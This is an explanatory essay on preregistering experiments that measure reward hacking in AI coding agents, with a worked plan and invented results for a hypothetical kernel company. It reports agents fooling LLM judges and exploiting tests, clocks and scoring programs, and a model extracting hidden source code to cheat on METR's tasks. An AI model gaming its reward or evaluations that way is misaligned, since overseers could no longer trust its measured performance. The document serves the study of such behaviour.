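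*Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of the predictions, measures and decision rules before collecting the data. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers can see the change.

Small choices in how a study is designed and analysed can greatly change its result. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe an earlier study of how far posts spread on social media. With the same data and model, a researcher could report predicting which posts would get ten re-posts with nearly 100% accuracy, or explaining only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a language model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers, the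 effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are especially vulnerable because trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies. Training 20 agents is expensive, but re-scoring their saved outputs is cheap. Three margins, four maximum pressures and three definitions of a hack already give 36 ways to analyse the same runs.

### Preregistration in machine learning, and the objections

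Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials. Psychologists took up the practice after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, though 97% of the original studies had reported them. The practice remains rare in AI, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that research venues do not require it.

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) is the best-known proposal for language research. Researchers answer a short list of questions on a public website that records the date. They may depart from the plan later if they report the change and the reason. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour *registered reports*, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. That would suit a test of removal,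 because "we found no fall" is a likely result and easy to leave unpublished.

Hofman and colleagues divide the record into two parts. Researchers complete the first before training, and the second after training but before they open the final test data. The second part has a field for changes to the plan. The kernel company would naturally complete the second part after its last training run and before anyone looks at the independent check.

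Six PhD students tried the form on a 90-minute task, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. But when interviewers asked the students what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described steps that would have reused the test data. Completing the form had not taught those three why it mattered, though six students is a very small sample.

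*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue between two invented philosophers, raises the objection that researchers can look at results first and register afterwards. If Hippocrates had ten soldiers with brain injuries, he could examine all ten and register only the hypothesis that worked. The kernel company could do the same, because it needs pilot runs to plan the experiment. To guard against this, it can disclose every pilot, as Vaccaro recommends, and use fresh random seeds for the main runs. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive a model's pretraining, went further. It reserved three seeds for later predictions and promised that nobody had looked at their results.

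Søgaard and colleagues also worry that people who have publicly predicted a result will work harder to find it. A partial remedy is for two people, one who expects removal and one who expects relocation, to agree on the rules and each publish a forecast.

A third objection is that preregistration doesn't make it any easier to support a claim of removal. One good result in one setting shows that a method can help, but showing that it doesn't help requires trying every setting. Support for removal likewise has to cover every level of optimization pressure up to the limit.

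One proposal is to require preregistration only where a false result could do serious harm, because it takes time and may push researchers towards safe, predictable questions. If this experiment wrongly found that grounding removes Goodhart effects, a company could respond by training its agents much harder against a faulty test, so preregistration should arguably be required here.

Even a preregistered measure can be a bad one, as Hofman and colleagues point out. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and cite the one that worked. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan in a code repository as a simple alternative to a registry, but whoever saves the file can set its date, so a registry run by someone else is safer.

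### What to fix, and in what order

The order matters because later choices depend on earlier ones. For instance, the company can't work out how many runs it needs until it knows the smallest fall it has to rule out.

The written plan starts with the experiment's arms, which under Vaccaro's template means listing exact model versions, complete prompts, limits on length and retries, and the history of the pilots. If the company tried 15 prompts for the judge before choosing one, readers need to know, because it may have chosen the prompt that made the judge easiest to fool.

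The independent check comes next, and the company should try it on known good and bad kernels before registering it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered questions to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but later realised that they tested factual recall. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in an addendum to the plan and kept the original questions as a control.

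The predictions should state the maximum pressure in nats and include a rule for runs that stall before reaching it. The definition of a hack needs a rule for tricks that nobody has seen before, or people will argue over every new one. The smallest fall in true value that matters should be a business decision, which the company makes by asking what loss would change its plans.

The record also needs a rule for handling censored runs (including runs that crash), the number of runs in each arm, and a stopping rule. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn against *optional stopping*, in which researchers keep collecting data until they get a result they like. Someone who tests for a difference at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

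The exploratory analyses come last. They may suggest new hypotheses but can't confirm them. Gringras fixed the design of one experiment before collecting its data but still labelled it exploratory, because the idea for it had come from the main results.

### Why the scoring rule has to come first

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

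| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts cheating as failure as a standard rule, so it did not have to choose a headline figure after the experiment. It still published all three figures and does not consider any of them robust.

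Each way of scoring cheated attempts has its own bias. Counting them as failures can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

The choice of how to count hacks could also reverse a comparison between the judge and the stopwatch. Suppose 20 of 100 kernels in the grounded arm are hacks and 48 of the other 80 are good. The success rate is 48% if hacks count as failures, 60% if the company discards them and 68% if they count as successes. If the judge arm's rate is 55%, grounding looks harmful under the first rule and helpful under the other two. For the curve of true value, each kernel should get the value the independent check assigns it, because discarding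 hacks would remove the outputs most likely to make the curve fall.

Gringras similarly reports that replacing a language-model judge with a program that searched for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

### Testing for the absence of a fall

In *equivalence testing*, the experimenter assumes that there is a fall as large as the margin until the data rule it out, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no fall.

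Gringras used this method to test whether *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's calls and tools, affect its measured safety. The registered margin was 2 percentage points in either direction. The experiment had more than 60,000 scored responses, enough to detect effects too small to matter. One scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was significantly different from zero but within the margin. Another lowered it by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

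But averages can hide large effects. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold with the 7.3-point effect made one model 16.8 points worse and another 18.8 points better. So the kernel company should say beforehand whether removal has to hold on average or within each type of program.

A rise in true value is welcome, so removal needs only one side of the test. With a margin of 3 points, the 95% upper bound on the fall has to be below 3. If the change between two saved versions of an agent varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, the bound depends on the number of runs as follows:

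| Runs in the arm | Added to the observed fall to get the bound | Largest observed fall that supports removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 points | none: true value has to rise by 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |

With five runs, a perfectly flat curve would leave the question open.

The definition of over-optimisation uses the largest fall between any two pressures, so the bound has to be below 3 for all 55 pairs of the eleven saved versions. Testing so many pairs doesn't make a false finding of removal more likely, because every pair has to pass.

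A claim that true value *did* fall needs a different test, because the largest of 55 noisy pairwise differences will look like a fall even if true value is level. One solution is to use half the runs to pick the pair with the largest fall and the other half to test only that pair.

### Forecasting when hacking begins

Predictions about onset should be probabilistic, since repeated runs of one recipe can reach onset at very different times. Deng and colleagues evaluated SimHack's forecasts of the 20th percentile of onset with the *pinball loss*, which adds 0.2 for each step that hacking begins later than forecast and 0.8 for each step that it begins earlier. If the forecast is step 200, an onset at step 300 gives a loss of 20 and an onset at step 100 gives a loss of 80. This weighting suits a developer who would much rather stop too soon than too late.

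The pinball loss needs an onset for every run, and censored runs have none. A simpler method is to divide the pressure scale into intervals and make "no onset by the end" one of the possible outcomes. Two forecasters might publish these probabilities for each grounded run:

| When hacking passes the stated rate | Forecaster who expects removal | Forecaster who expects delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 nats | 2% | 5% |
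| 10 to 20 nats | 3% | 15% |
| 20 to 40 nats | 5% | 50% |
| Not by 40 nats | 90% | 30% |

The *Brier score* compares each probability with what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0, and adds up the squared differences. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For a run with no onset, the first forecaster scores

$$0.02^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.05^2 + (1-0.90)^2 \approx 0.01$$

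and the second scores 0.77. If hacking begins at 30 nats, the scores are 1.71 and 0.37. Averaging over all the runs shows whose expectations were better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating honest probabilities.

### The decision table

With these methods, the company can write down what each hypothesis predicts for every kind of evidence, and which results would leave it undecided:

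| Evidence | Removal | Delay | Relocation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of true value in the grounded arm | The data rule out any fall of 3 points up to the maximum pressure | A confirmed fall, which starts later than in the judge arm | No fixed shape | The data neither rule out nor confirm a fall, or the judge arm never fell |
| Onset of hacking | Most runs stay clean, and follow-up was long enough | Runs reach onset, but later than under the judge | Judge-fooling seldom takes hold, but boundary hacking does | Too few onsets, or runs too short |
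| Discovery curve | Flattens early | New kinds keep appearing at higher pressure | Flat for tricks aimed at a judge, rising for attacks on the measurement | Too few hacks to sort into kinds |
| Trend with ability and task length | Falls stay within the margin | A fall appears or grows | Boundary hacks become more common | Too few levels to show a trend |
| Displaced share | Near zero if hacking has ended too | No prediction | Clearly above zero | Judge-fooling barely fell |

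These rows shouldn't be weighted equally. The company uses only the curve to distinguish removal from delay, and it uses the hack rates behind the displaced share to judge relocation. The other rows affect how far to trust a verdict outside the tested range. Relocation can occur with either removal or delay, so the company gives one verdict on removal or delay and another on relocation.

People find it hard to write "undecided" after an expensive experiment, so it helps to have the wording ready. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a robotics model, lists each decision rule beside its verdict, and one verdict is "cannot be settled at this budget". The researchers committed the rule for that verdict 1.3 hours before the first main data arrived, and another rule two minutes before launching the runs it governed. The two-minute gap shows that the second rule came before its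 runs, but not that anyone had considered it for long.

*Natural Ungrokking* marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It marks a prediction unscoreable when an instrument or intervention fails a validity check, and never changes that mark to a pass or a failure.

### How seven sets of predictions fared

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the study with exact scores for explanations of access-control decisions, contains an unusually full record of this kind. The researchers committed seven sets of predictions before repeating their experiment with other software, models and settings. Apart from the set on real public policies, nine predictions held, six failed and one held only within measurement error. Four more concerned a larger model, which ran out of memory, so nobody could score them. Damage here means the loss in true score compared with training on the exact reward:

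| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding padded explanations does more damage than using an outdated policy | True in every configuration | Held |
| A verifier that ignores precision will do damage above 0.05 | 0.122 | Held |
| Damage rises steadily with the model's starting ability | No higher with a better-trained Qwen model | Failed |
| Twice as much training makes a weak model do damage | −0.011, with a standard error of 0.037 | Failed |
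| Matching the number of trainable parameters restores the original, larger damage | 0.083, against 0.084 before | Failed |
| Damage increases with each rise in random error | 0.024, 0.018, 0.071 | Held only within error |

Some predictions were rivals that could not both come true, so the count of nine against six isn't a success rate. One was that changing the precision of the trainable weights would produce damage above 0.15, and its rival was that doing so would change the damage by less than 0.04. In a similar pair about compressing the model's other weights, both predictions failed, and the researchers left that question open, as their own rule required.

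The predictions of size were the least accurate. The formula from the original experiment predicted damage of 0.311 from the padding reward and 0.389 from the outcome-only reward, but the first repetition found 0.084 and 0.033. Both results were in the predicted direction, so without a written forecast it would have been easy to report only the direction.

They amended two of the sets of predictions after seeing some data. They had based one set on scores from only eight test requests, and later revised it using scores from 96. The new predictions were lower and therefore closer to the results. Because they disclosed the change, readers can see that the old predictions would have missed by even more.

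The other amendment concerned the real public policies. Two attempts at training had failed, one because the model gave the same answer every time and the other because it had already solved the task. The researchers changed the starting model and added a validity check, which required the exact arm to lack a learning signal in fewer than 60 of its 150 steps. It lacked one in 85, so the experiment could not count as a second measurement of damage. The check also kept the researchers from counting a prediction that had nominally come true, that overgenerous verifiers do more damage for the same ranking error. That success was meaningless because every measured damage was within about one standard error of zero.

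Two of the criteria were too easy to pass. The researchers counted a result as stable if a second random seed gave a figure within two combined standard errors of the first. The outcome-only reward caused damage of 0.019 with one seed and 0.094 with the other, and it passed because the rule allowed a difference of 0.082. Noisier measurements make such a rule easier to pass. The prediction about the precision of the trainable weights has the same flaw. The damage changed by only 0.007, but the standard error of that change is about 0.037, so changes well beyond 0.04 remain plausible and an equivalence test would have been inconclusive.

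They were stricter about their most striking successful prediction, that models would pad their explanations. They wrote it down before the run, but the note had no timestamp, so they call it "predicted" rather than "preregistered".

### A preregistration for the coding agent

The kernel company's record could fit on a page or two:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Arms | A judge rewards one arm and a stopwatch the other. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter agent and have the same problems, settings and access to files. A second pair of arms uses a 1-billion-parameter agent. |
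| Independent check | The percentage of 500 private customer programs for which the agent's kernel is correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the customer's present code. A separate machine does the timing, and nobody sees the results until all training ends. |
| Maximum pressure | 40 nats, with a saved version every 4 nats. A run that stalls stops after 4,000 steps. If fewer than 18 runs in an arm reach 40 nats, conclusions extend only to the pressure that 18 reached. |
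| Hacks | Text that aims to sway a judge counts as judge-fooling. Code that gains score by exploiting the tests, clock, log or scoring program counts as a boundary hack, even if nobody has seen the trick before. Two auditors who don't know the arm inspect 50 rewarded kernels from each run's last version, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Smallest fall that matters | 3 points |
| Censored runs | Onset is the first step at which 20% of sampled kernels are hacks. A run without an onset counts as censored at its last step. If the hardware fails, the run counts as censored at that point and the next seed on the list replaces it. |
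| Number of runs | 20 per arm, because the pilots showed a standard deviation of 4 points between runs |
| Stopping rule | The company ends no run because of its results and adds no runs afterwards. |
| Removal | The 95% upper bound on the fall is below 3 points for all 55 pairs of versions in the grounded arm, and the judge arm has a confirmed fall. |
| Confirmed fall | The first ten seeds pick the pair with the largest fall. In the other ten, the 95% lower bound for that pair is above 3 points. |
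| Delay | Both arms have a confirmed fall, and the grounded arm turns at least 8 nats later. |
| Relocation | Judge-fooling is lower and boundary hacking higher in the grounded arm, and both 95% intervals lie beyond 5 points. Relocation fails if either interval lies wholly below 5 points. |
| Validity checks | Engineers regrade 400 early and 400 late kernels. If the check's average error has shifted by more than 3 points, there is no verdict on removal or delay. |
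| Forecasts | The two sets of probabilities for onset, ranked by average Brier score |
| Exploratory | Fitted formulas, memory use and anything else |

A result counts as delay only if the turning points are at least 8 nats apart, because testing versions 4 nats apart can't locate a turning point precisely. Confidence intervals for hack rates treat each run as one unit.

Suppose the experiment gives these results. In the judge arm, true value peaks at 62 after 12 nats and ends at 45, and the second ten seeds confirm the fall. In the grounded arm, true value rises to 71 at 36 nats and ends at 70. The largest fall is 1 point, with an upper bound of 2.5. Judge-fooling falls from 30% in the judge arm to 1% in the grounded arm, and boundary hacking rises from 2% to 16%. The interval for that rise is 7 to 21 points. Hacking passes the 20% rate in 11 of the 20 grounded runs, two of them between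 10 and 20 nats and nine later.

The verdicts are removal up to 40 nats and relocation, with a displaced share of 14/29, or 0.48. The company committed in its record to reporting both true value and hacking, and the result looks like a success only on true value. The forecaster who expected delay also did better on onset, with an average score of 0.62 against 0.95. Boundary hacking was only 5% with the smaller agent. Two agent sizes are too few to establish a trend, but together with the onsets they are a good reason to repair the tests before training past 40 nats.

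In a second invented result, the judge arm behaves as before, but the grounded arm peaks at 70 after 32 nats and ends at 66. The upper bound on this 4-point fall is 5.5, so the data don't support removal. The second ten seeds also show a 4-point fall, but its lower bound is 1.7, so they don't confirm the fall and the data don't support delay. Boundary hacking rises from 2% to 3%, with an interval from −1 to 3 points, so the data don't support relocation either. Only one grounded run reaches onset, and the forecaster who expected removal scores much better on that measure, 0.10 to 0.75.

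The verdict on removal and delay is "undecided". Without written predictions, the company could have stopped the graph at 32 nats and announced removal, or lowered the margin to 1 point and announced delay. An engineer then notices that the late kernels use far more memory, which would explain a fall without hacks, but this finding is exploratory and needs its own test.

It would take about 100 new runs to have an 80% chance of confirming that a 4-point fall exceeds 3 points. Training further is probably better, because if the fall is real and reaches 8 points by 60 nats, 20 new runs under a new preregistration should be enough to confirm it.
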